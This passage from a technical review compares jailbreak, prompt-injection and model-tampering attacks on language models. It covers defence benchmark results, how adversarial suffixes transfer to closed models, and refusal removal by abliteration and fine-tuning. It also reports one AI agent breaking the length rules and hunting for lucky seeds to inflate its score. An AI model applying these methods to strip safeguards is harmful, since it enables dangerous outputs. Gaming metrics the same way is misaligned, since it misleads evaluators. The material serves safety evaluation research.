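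They used four kinds of attack. The gradient attack was GCG, the reinforcement learning attack trained an attacker model, and the search attack used an evolutionary method in which a language model rewrote the most promising attempts. For the fourth, they held a public competition with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants. They ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence.

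| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% (search) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | About 95% (search) |
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradients) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
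| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested (reinforcement learning) |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% (search) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter messages with a separate model | 90% or more (search) |
| PIGuard | Filters messages with a separate model | 71% (search) |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task (reinforcement learning) |
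| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence (search) |

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the researchers checked them by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring. Success also depended on the underlying model. When the defence used GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time.

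At least one person succeeded in every scenario the human participants faced, including 29 that the search attack also tried. The search succeeded in 69% of those 29, with up to 800 queries per scenario. This compares the combined results of many people with a single run of a program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

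Nasr and colleagues judge that current gradient attacks "are still unreliable", and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They describe existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and needing a lot of tuning. Their opinion deserves some weight, since Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini also co-wrote the original GCG paper. But their experiments barely test it. They used gradients against only one defence, RPO, where GCG scored 96% and reinforcement learning 98%.

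On 200 requests, a two-point gap would be four requests, so this is close to a tie. The reinforcement learning attack on RPO had grey-box rather than black-box access, because the score that guided it included the probability the target model assigned to a harmful reply. The result does show that gradients were not needed to break this defence. Reinforcement learning alone succeeded on 98% of the requests, so adding GCG could have raised the combined rate by at most two points.

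### Stronger algorithms

GCG dates from 2023, so poor results with it may reflect a weak algorithm more than a limit on what gradients can do. *Claudini* provides a good deal of evidence for this. The researchers gave AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 published attack methods and asked them to write better ones. The agents worked without supervision, repeatedly proposing an algorithm, testing it on a fixed compute budget and reading the results.

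One set of tests measured only how well each algorithm searched. Each had the same amount of computation to find a 15-token string that made a model output ten random tokens. The researchers averaged the losses over five models.

| Algorithm | Average loss (lower is better) | Loss on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four methods without gradients | 10.5 to 15.7 | 8.7 to 13.6 |
| GCG, default settings | 4.43 | 4.15 |
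| GCG, tuned settings | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| Best published method, default settings | 3.23 | 3.41 |
| Best published method, tuned settings | 2.51 | 3.16 |
| Best method written by an agent | 1.85 | 4.17 |

GCG found much better strings than the methods without gradients. But the test favours gradient methods, because the researchers removed the templates and judges that some of the other attacks depend on, and persuasive rewording can't help with random tokens. Even so, one gradient method had an average loss of 17.8, worse than all four methods without gradients. On Llama-2-7B, tuned GCG did better than the agents' best algorithm.

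The new algorithms also did well in more realistic attacks. One test was to get GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, to pass 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method succeeded on 48% of them, and the best agent-written one on 80%. An evaluator with full access to the weights in early 2026 could therefore have run the best published algorithm and still missed a large share of the successful attacks.

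On the 70-billion-weight Meta-SecAlign, the best agent-written algorithms raised the attack success rate from 82% to 100%. Nasr and colleagues had broken the same model with their search attack but had not tried gradients on it. Their 96% success rate is for a harder task, in which the model had to take harmful actions with software tools, so the two figures don't show which approach is better.

The agents mostly combined and tuned published ideas, and *Claudini* treats its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. The judgement that gradient attacks are unreliable was fair for the algorithms of 2025 but may not hold for the newer ones. Only the developers, or evaluators with white-box access, can directly test how the newer algorithms perform against the strongest closed models.

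### What a fair comparison must hold equal

An evaluator deciding whether to ask for the weights needs to know what gradients add to a good query-only search. Suppose a query-only attack succeeds on 80 of 100 requests and a gradient attack succeeds on 60. Together they could succeed on anywhere from 80 to 100, depending on how many requests both attacks succeed on. Gradients might therefore be worth having even if the gradient attack succeeds on fewer requests, so a study should report which requests each attack succeeded on as well as how many.

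Both attacks have to target the same version of the model, with the same settings, filters and requests. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, switching from general to coding requests tripled GCG's success on gpt-oss-20b.

A fair comparison also needs the same judge and the same number of judged answers per request. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study of Llama-2-13B that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG. For the new attack, the study collected 392 answers to each request and used the one that looked most harmful. For GCG, it used a single answer, generated with the last of the 500 strings GCG had produced. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have tried 392 of GCG's strings. The number of answers can also reverse a ranking of models. Beyer and colleagues found that, after 250 steps of GCG, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama-3.1-8B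 with one answer per request (20% vs. 37% attack success), but less safe with 50 (87% vs. 79%).

The same judge may make different mistakes on each attack. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that gibberish strings may produce confused answers more often, and that judges sometimes count these answers as harmful. This would inflate GCG's score relative to an attack in plain language. Evaluators should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each attack.

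Compute is harder to equalize. In image tests, researchers usually limit how far the attacker may alter the picture, but text has no such natural limit. *AdversariaLLM* tracks the number of queries, the time taken and the number of computing operations, and the choice of measure can change which attack does best. On Llama-3.1-8B, Beyer and colleagues got harmful answers to 46% of requests by sampling 50 answers to each without an attack string, and to 79% by sampling 50 answers after 250 steps of GCG. Those 250 steps used as much computation as sampling 23,000 more answers. Sampling 1,000 answers without an attack string succeeded on 65% of requests, and in a study by Angell and colleagues, with different requests and a different judge, sampling 10,000 answers from the same model succeeded on 74%. With equal computation, GCG's lead might be small or disappear.

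The right unit depends on the attacker. Someone whose account the provider may close cares about the number of queries, while someone running their own copy of the model cares about computation. The two methods also work well together. Beyer and colleagues raised the success rate of existing attacks by up to 37 percentage points with the same computation by doing fewer steps and sampling more answers.

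Both attacks should also start from the same prompt, because Beyer and colleagues found that one method's handwritten templates were already so effective on two models that the search had little left to improve. If the starting prompts differ, a study should report how often each one works without any search.

Human effort is the easiest condition to overlook. In *Claudini*, 100 rounds of automatic tuning brought GCG almost level with the best of its untuned successors. Researchers who carefully tune their own attack but run GCG with its default settings may therefore report an improvement that comes entirely from the tuning. Effort also differed between the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A different researcher ran each kind of automated attack. The gradient attack followed the 2023 recipe, while the reinforcement learning attacker could read how each defence worked.

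Extra effort can also improve a score without improving the attack. When one of the agents in *Claudini* ran out of ideas, it made its strings longer than the rules allowed and searched for random seeds that happened to score well. Its results improved greatly on the request it was tuning on, but not on unseen requests. The final comparison should therefore use requests that neither side has used for tuning.

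## Testing whether attack strings carry over to other models

An attacker without a closed model's weights can run GCG on an open-weight model, called a surrogate, and then try the resulting strings on the closed model. A string transfers if it works on both.

An evaluator gains less from a closed model's weights when attack strings found on surrogate models usually work on it, because anyone who can query the model already has much of what gradients offer. If transfer is rare, the weights let an evaluator find strings that outsiders would struggle to find. Suppose queries alone get harmful answers to 70 of 100 requests, strings from surrogates add 10, and gradients from the closed model add another 5. Weight access has then raised the estimate by 5 points, but an evaluator who never tried surrogates might attribute 15 points to it.

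### The first results on closed models

Zou and colleagues tested transfer in their 2023 paper on GCG. They used two open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, in two sizes each as surrogates. To make a string more general, the search summed the losses of all four surrogates across 25 harmful requests. The researchers then tried the string on 388 new requests to five closed models.

| Target | Request alone | Request plus "start with 'Sure, here's'" | One string from all four surrogates | Any of four strings |
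|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The four strings in the last column are the one from all four surrogates, two from Vicuna alone, and one that joins these three. The paper's text gives slightly higher totals than its table for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%). PaLM 2 looks more vulnerable than it should next to the others, because the researchers drew eight replies to each of its prompts and counted a success if any of them complied.

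The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal for Claude Instant 1. The better of the two strings made with only Vicuna succeeded on 2.6% of requests, while the string made with both Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded on 37.6%. On GPT-4, the success rate was lower with Guanaco (29.1%) than without it (34.5%).

### Two attempts that mostly failed

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. Using the same sets of surrogates, they made three strings per set and measured how much each string raised the share of harmful answers. The strings worked on some models but not others. For Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average rise was zero, even on the requests they had used to make the strings.

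The models that resisted the strings had all been trained on people's or AI models' preferences between answers, as well as on examples of good answers. Strings made on one such model did not reliably work on another, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Some of these failures may come from a weak search. When the researchers optimized strings directly on Llama-2-13B, its rate of harmful answers rose by only 4 points on average. Two of the three strings optimized jointly on both sizes of Llama 2 got no harmful answers from either. A string that fails on the model it was optimized on is unlikely to work on others, and the newer algorithms in *Claudini* might have produced better strings. The Vicuna results are harder to explain this way, since GCG works on Vicuna nearly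 every time.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked over 40 open models that take both pictures and text. They used gradients to adjust a picture until the model answered harmful requests shown with it. This always worked on the attacked model, usually within 500 steps, so a weak search can't explain why the pictures had almost no effect on other models. A picture optimized on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

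Transfer improved only when the models were nearly identical. In one test, four models had the same starting components and overlapping training data. An image optimized on the first model produced answers that scored about 87.5% on a measure of how harmful and useful they were. On the other three, the same image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimized an image on eight close relatives of a target model, it worked on most targets almost as well as an image optimized on the target itself, but outsiders seldom have access to eight close relatives of a closed model.

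### Other requests and other models

A string can carry over to new requests, to new models, or both, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. In the original GCG experiments, a string optimized for 25 requests to Llama-2-7B worked on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 new requests to the same model, so it hardly depended on the request. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that strings made for one request to Mistral-7B worked on 51.3% of unrelated requests to it. But Meade and colleagues could not get strings to carry over reliably from Llama-2-7B to a larger Llama-2 model.

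The most detailed study of both kinds of transfer is *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, October 2025). It used four open models with 1 to 13 billion weights: Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna. It tested 10,000 strings per model, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests.

Within each model, success varied widely across requests and strings. Some requests were vulnerable to many strings, and some strings worked on many requests. A string could fail on the request it was made for but work on others. The attacks succeeded most often on Qwen and much less often on Llama 3.2.

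In the study's comparison of Llama 3.2 and Qwen, strings made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. Ball and colleagues describe this as transfer from a more aligned model (one with more effective safety training) to a less aligned one. That is plausible, since a string that works on a harder target may also work on an easier one. But one pair of models can't establish the rule, and Qwen was also easier to attack with strings made on Qwen itself. Either way, transfer would be harder for an outsider who makes strings on surrogate models, because closed models tend to be harder targets than the surrogates.

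Ball and colleagues also looked for measurements that predict whether a string will work. Let v be the average activations on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Earlier work had found that moving a model's activations along v makes it refuse more, and moving them the other way makes it refuse less. If a₀ is the activations for a request alone and a₁ those with the string added, then

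push = a₀ · v − a₁ · v.

Push, which measures how far a string moves the model away from refusing, was the strongest predictor of success overall. Within the four models, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 to 37, with the other measurements at their averages. For Llama 3.2 strings on Qwen, the same increase multiplied the odds by about 4. Too few Qwen strings succeeded on Llama 3.2 to show any pattern.

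In three of the four models, strings also worked less often on requests that activated v more strongly to begin with. Changes at right angles to v had smaller effects that varied between models. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a string would carry over from one to the other.

To check that the push matters, Ball and colleagues changed GCG to reward it. On Llama 3.2, the share of request–string pairs that worked rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but rewarding the push too heavily made the strings less effective than those from unmodified GCG. An outsider could do the same, but would have to measure the push on a surrogate model.

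### Closed models and their open relatives

Many developers publish small models and keep stronger ones closed. If attack strings carry over well between models in the same family, the published models could serve as good surrogates for the closed ones.

The clearest evidence of a family effect comes from Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to make strings for prompt injection attacks on AI agents, then tried the strings on seven other models. Some strings were made for one task, and others for many tasks at once.

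| Target | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

Models about 60 times the size of the surrogate were still vulnerable if they came from the same family, while closed models from other developers mostly were not. The test only included strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once, so a new string would do worse on average. However, this version of GCG was weak. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggestions with random tokens, the attack did about as well, so a better search might find strings that work on more models.

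Outsiders can still attack GPT-5 successfully despite these low transfer rates. In the same study, a tree search that queried GPT-5 directly succeeded about 5% of the time, and one version succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks. The gap between transferred and direct attacks may be even larger for jailbreaks. Most of the attacks compared in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) scored 0% on GPT-5 and the best scored 18.67%, but He and colleagues' tree search reached 50% on a different set of requests. An attack's failure to transfer therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from outsiders, who can use other methods.

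OpenAI has published open-weight models, so GPT-5 is a useful test of whether access to a related model helps attackers. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took the 40 most harmful attacks that a query-only search had found on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and replayed them word for word on closed models. The attacks were simulated conversations rather than gibberish strings. Their average success rates were lower on two Claude models (16.2% and 6.2%) than on a group of targets that included GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

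This fits the idea that related models share weaknesses, but the Claude models may be harder to attack in general, and Gemini is unrelated to gpt-oss. A better test would develop equally strong attacks on gpt-oss and on an unrelated open model, then compare how well the two sets work on GPT-5. The same study found that attacks developed on smaller or different open models worked comparatively poorly on gpt-oss-120b, and it recommends using large open models as surrogates.

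Even between closely related models, transfer depends heavily on the task. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks on AI agents that keep a memory of earlier sessions. The researchers tuned prompts on GPT-5-mini and reused them on GPT-5. The success rate fell from 80% to 70% with one type of memory and from 85% to 0% with another, probably because the latter attack needed more exact formatting.

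*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) optimized attack strings on a small surrogate, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and tried them on Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family. The strings succeeded on 99% of requests to the surrogate and 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, although one passage of the paper names a different surrogate. The paper concludes that more computation would not have raised the 15%, because success had levelled off. But the search ran for only ten steps of GCG, compared with the usual 500, so a longer search might have found better strings.

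None of these experiments tested attack strings found with gradients on the strongest closed models of late 2026. The evidence tentatively suggests that such strings seldom transfer between different developers' models, but a developer shouldn't rely on this if it has published the weights of a model closely related to its closed one.

### After fine-tuning

A company may take an open model, fine-tune it and offer the result as a closed service. Outsiders then have the weights of the original model, which seems like an ideal surrogate for the fine-tuned one.

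Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, made strings on three open models and tried them on fine-tuned variants of the same models. Success fell to zero in every case, but the researchers had fine-tuned the variants specifically to defeat attacks of this kind. The training steers an attacker's search towards rare tokens, which either don't work or reveal the attacker. The success rate excludes any harmful answer whose prompt contains enough of these tokens to be traced. Strings made on the original models are unlikely to contain them, so the zeros probably reflect failed attacks rather than excluded successes. The results don't show how well strings would carry over to models with ordinary fine-tuning.

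*One Leak Away* (2025) studied more ordinary fine-tuning and found that attacks developed on a model can carry over to models fine-tuned from it. The attacker trains a classifier to predict, from the original model's activations, which jailbreaks will still work after fine-tuning, then adjusts each prompt until the classifier predicts it will succeed. The attacker needs the original model's weights but not those of the fine-tuned model.

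Further training can weaken an attack even when it isn't intended as a defense. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained a model for two more passes through the same data, an attack image that had scored about 87.5% on the earlier version scored about 40%. Without an attack, the score was about 30%. Evaluators should therefore retest old strings after each update rather than assume they still work or have stopped working.

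### Why some strings transfer

One explanation is that models form similar internal representations, meaning patterns of activations, so a string that exploits a flaw in one model's representations finds the same flaw in another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded which 100 other prompts had the closest activations to each one. For two models,

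similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either.

In one experiment, 33 jailbreaks were tested on 313 harmful requests, with ten replies each. The stronger a jailbreak was on the first model, the more likely it was to work on the second, and this relationship held reliably when the two models were very similar. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so similarity seems to be sufficient for good transfer but not necessary. Most of these jailbreaks were not strings optimized using gradients.

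The same researchers also changed the similarity directly. They trained one open model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with some of its own refusals. This made the two models' representations more alike, and attacks made on the imitator then worked better on the model it had copied, which is better evidence than a correlation that similarity helps attacks carry over. Someone with only black-box access can therefore improve their surrogate by collecting the target's harmless answers, which few filters would stop.

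Wertheizer and colleagues found that the link between model similarity and the transfer of GCG strings depends on whether the models belong to the same family. Within a family, more similar models had more transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer. Their measure of similarity differs from the one used by Angell and colleagues, but if the link reverses between families, shared representations can't fully explain transfer.

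They also trained a version of Mistral whose representations of harmful requests differed from another model's. The share of attacks that transferred fell from 36% to about 1%, which they take as support for the explanation. But the share still fell to 0% when they left out the part of the training that pushes the representations apart and kept only the refusal training. That model also refused many more harmless requests. The drop in transferred attacks may therefore owe more to the refusal training than to the change in representations.

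Similar training data may also explain why attack strings transfer. Zou and colleagues point out that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which could be why its strings worked so well on GPT-3.5. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation, though GPT-3.5 may simply be easier to attack. A single string made on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success stayed low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. The imitation experiment also supports the data explanation, but it can't distinguish it from the shared-representations explanation, because copying a model's answers is what made the representations alike. Both explanations may be right, with similar training data producing the similar representations that let strings transfer.

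A string that works perfectly on a surrogate can fail on other models because of overfitting. A long search starts to exploit quirks of the surrogate that other models don't share. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this in a 500-step run, where success on closed models rose during the first half and then fell, while the loss on the surrogates kept falling slightly. Stopping earlier would have produced a string that worked better on the closed models despite its higher surrogate loss.

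Using several surrogates should reduce overfitting, and it helped on Claude Instant 1. But the pictures that worked on eight models and no others show that it isn't always enough. Eight surrogates can share quirks that the target lacks, which would explain why only surrogates closely related to the target helped.

### Choosing the best of 100 strings

Suppose an attacker uses a surrogate model to make 100 attack strings, then tries each on 50 requests to a closed model, for a total of 5,000 queries. The strings' true success rates differ widely, with 90 working on 1% of requests, nine on 10%, and one on 40%.

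| What the rate describes | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A string picked at random | (90 × 1% + 9 × 10% + 1 × 40%) ÷ 100 | 2.2% |
| The best string | The highest of the 100 rates | 40% |
| Any of the 100 strings | 1 − 0.99^90 × 0.90^9 × 0.60 | 91% |

The last figure assumes that the strings succeed independently. It would usually be lower in practice, because some requests are hard for all of them.

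For a worst-case estimate, 40% or more is the right figure if the attacker can make the 5,000 queries, or if someone else does and posts the best string. For an attacker whose account would be closed after a few tries, the figure is much closer to 2.2%. The 40% reflects search as well as transfer, since the attacker found the best string by searching on the target, so it should be compared with a query-only attack that also gets 5,000 queries.

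Luck can inflate the best result even when no string is better than the others. If all 100 strings really work on 4% of requests, each should succeed on about two of the 50. But there is roughly a 77% chance that at least one succeeds on six or more, which would be reported as a success rate of 12% or higher. Testing the chosen string on new requests removes this error.

Published results often involve this kind of selection. Zou and colleagues' success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 47.4% with one string to 86.6% when success with any of four strings counted. *SALSA* (2026), which trains a model to produce attack strings, reports 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 100 strings. A rival method, also with 100 strings, scored 98% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 22% on GPT-4o. Its success on GPT-4o depended heavily on which surrogate models had supplied its training strings.

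Hofer and colleagues instead selected on the surrogate, keeping only cases where a string had worked on Qwen3-4B. An outsider could do this without querying the target, but the resulting rate applies only to strings that already worked on the surrogate. If a study reports the average rate, the best rate and the number of queries used to choose strings, readers can pick the figure that fits the attacker they have in mind.

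## Removing refusals by changing activations or weights

Attack strings change only a model's input text, whereas tampering changes its weights, or its activations while it runs. This lets an evaluator ask directly for what they want and test whether the model can do something it would otherwise refuse to do.

### Ways of changing a model

Perturbing activations is the kind of tampering most like the gradient search for strings. The evaluator adds small amounts to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the first layer) or to the activations in a later layer, using gradients to choose the amounts that best bring out the suppressed answer. Unlike GCG, this search isn't limited to real tokens, but a chat user couldn't type the result.

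Another method removes a direction linked to refusal. Let r be the direction that Ball and colleagues used to measure push (average activations on harmful requests minus those on harmless ones), scaled to length one. Removing it from the activations x gives

x′ = x − (x · r) r.

If x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then x′ is (0, 4). The change removes only the part of the model's activations along r. An evaluator can make this change each time the model runs, or alter the weights once so that they stop producing anything along r. Neither version involves training. People who share altered open models often call the permanent version abliteration.

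Developers prune a model by setting the weights that matter least to zero, which reduces the compute needed to run it. Pruning uses no harmful examples, so it tests whether harmful behavior stays suppressed after a routine change to the model.

Brief fine-tuning is the most widely used method. The evaluator trains the model on a few dozen examples of compliance, or on text from the suppressed subject. LoRA, a common shortcut, cuts the cost by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) cites earlier work that used LoRA to reduce the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight chat model to about 1% for under $200. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also reduce refusals, so a company that adapts an open model for its own customers may weaken the safeguards by accident.

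### Sixty-five models with suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues compared tampering with attacks on the input. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model at different points in each method's training and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. Hazardous knowledge was measured with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for knowledge useful to a weapons maker. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

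They ran five input attacks on each model: two gradient methods (GCG and an older one), a search guided by token probabilities, an attacker model that rewrote its prompts, and a handwritten prompt. Of the six tampering attacks, one changed the embeddings, one changed later activations, one pruned 15% of the weights, one fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers, with and without LoRA. Each attack had to work for every question at once, which made it less likely to raise the score by pushing the model towards particular answers without recovering any knowledge.

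A method can suppress biology by ruining the whole model, so Che and colleagues scored each one with

unlearning score = (drop in hazardous-biology accuracy − drop in general ability) ÷ (original accuracy − 25%).

General ability is measured with two multiple-choice tests and a conversation test, which counts for half. An overall score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on questions about hazardous biology and has lost no general ability. The table shows the best version from each method.

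| Method | Accuracy before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
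| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Representation rerouting trains a model so that its activations on hazardous topics point in an unrelated direction. An evaluator limited to input attacks would have measured the rerouted model's accuracy at 28%, barely above guessing, and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering with the model's activations or weights restored accuracy to 66%, close to the 70% measured before rerouting. Across the eight methods, the best input attack raised accuracy by about 5 points on average, and the best tampering attack raised it by about 34.

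On the original model, which had no suppressed abilities, tampering reached 71% and an input attack reached 75%. Tampering therefore adds most when training has suppressed an ability the model still has. An evaluator can measure an unsuppressed ability with queries.

The 66% probably doesn't reflect much new biology learned from the papers used for fine-tuning. The same attacks raised the original model's accuracy by only one point, so the papers contained little that it did not already know. In another run, Che and colleagues took a single training step on 64 excerpts from papers without hazardous content. Accuracy rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, which is hard to explain as new learning.

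The paper says that all its fine-tuning took at most 16 steps, although its appendix lists some runs of 25 and 50. Either way, it took little compute. Sixteen steps take 16 forward and 16 backward passes through the model, while the GCG runs took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes. The passes differ in length, so the comparison is rough.

GCG ran for only 10 to 50 steps instead of the usual 500, and it had to find one string that worked for all the questions. A longer search, or one of the newer algorithms from *Claudini*, might have recovered more than two points from the rerouted model. GCG's limited search therefore explains part of the 38-point gap between the two kinds of attack on that model, but probably not most of it, since one step of fine-tuning recovered so much.

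### Whether tampering predicts attacks on the input

Evaluators cannot test a closed model against prompts that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues propose tampering as a substitute for such tests. They claim that fine-tuning usually matches or beats the best input attack, and that models vulnerable to tampering also tend to be vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

For the first claim, they compared the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. When they repeated the comparison with an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

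These proportions are high, but the 65 models are far from independent trials because all of them derive from one model with 8 billion weights, and most come in groups of eight that differ only in how long the same training ran. The five exceptions show that fine-tuning can still do worse than a good prompt, which matters to anyone who wants a guarantee.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to get harmful answers from nine published versions of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on eight of them. Someone had already trained the ninth to comply with everything, so it had no refusals left to remove. But fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a stronger, multi-turn input attack sold by the company Haize Labs.

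The evidence for the second claim is more mixed. On the 65 models, the milder kinds of tampering (changes to embeddings and activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text) tracked the input attacks best. Only pruning and harmless fine-tuning clearly tracked the Institute's secret attack. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well all 11 attacks worked, which suggests quite different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

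Che and colleagues also used the results of four attacks to predict how well the best input attack would do on a model. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. The appendix describes the same comparison in terms of R², the share of variation explained, but the gain is small either way. Including tampering attacks did not improve predictions of how well input attacks did on average.

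The researchers think this understates the value of tampering because their input attacks resembled one another. GCG and the older gradient method had a correlation of 0.88, so each predicted the other well, but a new kind of attack might resemble neither. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The results were less encouraging when the researchers switched from WMDP-Bio to the Institute's own biology test, where most tampering results added little predictive value beyond the models' ordinary WMDP-Bio scores.

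In the nine-model experiment, tampering did not clearly correlate with the five input attacks, though it did correlate with Cascade. Nine models are too few to be conclusive, since a correlation across nine models must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

In the mid-2025 talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper goes further than these results and argues that a closed model could be presented as safe if it resists brief fine-tuning, because fine-tuning brings out harmful abilities at least as well as any other known method. The 64 of 65 result supports his claim for knowledge that training has suppressed in one small model. The Cascade result is a reason to run strong input attacks as well.

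### Larger models and the quality of their answers

Tampering could matter less for large models if their safety training went deeper. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They measured how often each model complied with dangerous requests and how many WMDP questions it got right, and multiplied the two:

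effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

The safety gap is how much this number rises when someone removes the safeguards. The researchers removed them by taking out the refusal direction or by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Tampering barely changed accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. A model with 85% accuracy would score about 0.04 at 5% compliance and 0.81 at 95%. The gap between original and altered models therefore widens with size, and it also widened in a second family, Qwen 2.5. Tests of only the original models would have shown low scores that barely changed with size, except for the 70-billion-weight Llama, which complied more often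 even before it was altered.

The score is rough. A model that complied with 95% of requests and guessed every multiple-choice answer would still get 0.24. The accuracy figure also comes from harmless questions, and the toolkit counts whichever of the four letters has the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused. Measuring accuracy this way needs only grey-box access. Tampering adds evidence that the model will write out answers to dangerous requests, but the toolkit doesn't check whether those answers are correct.

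The paper does measure how tampering affects answers in general. On 100 trivia questions, an AI judge rated the fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 points lower than the originals', with smaller drops for larger models. Removing the refusal direction barely lowered the ratings. Dombrowski and colleagues could not try that method on the 405-billion-weight model, so their only results for the largest size come from fine-tuning.

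Loss of quality from tampering can badly distort a worst-case estimate. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They gave answers a harm score from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. When they chose settings by harm score alone, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on a general knowledge test, leaving it willing to answer but largely useless. They therefore counted only settings that lowered a model's general score by at most a tenth.

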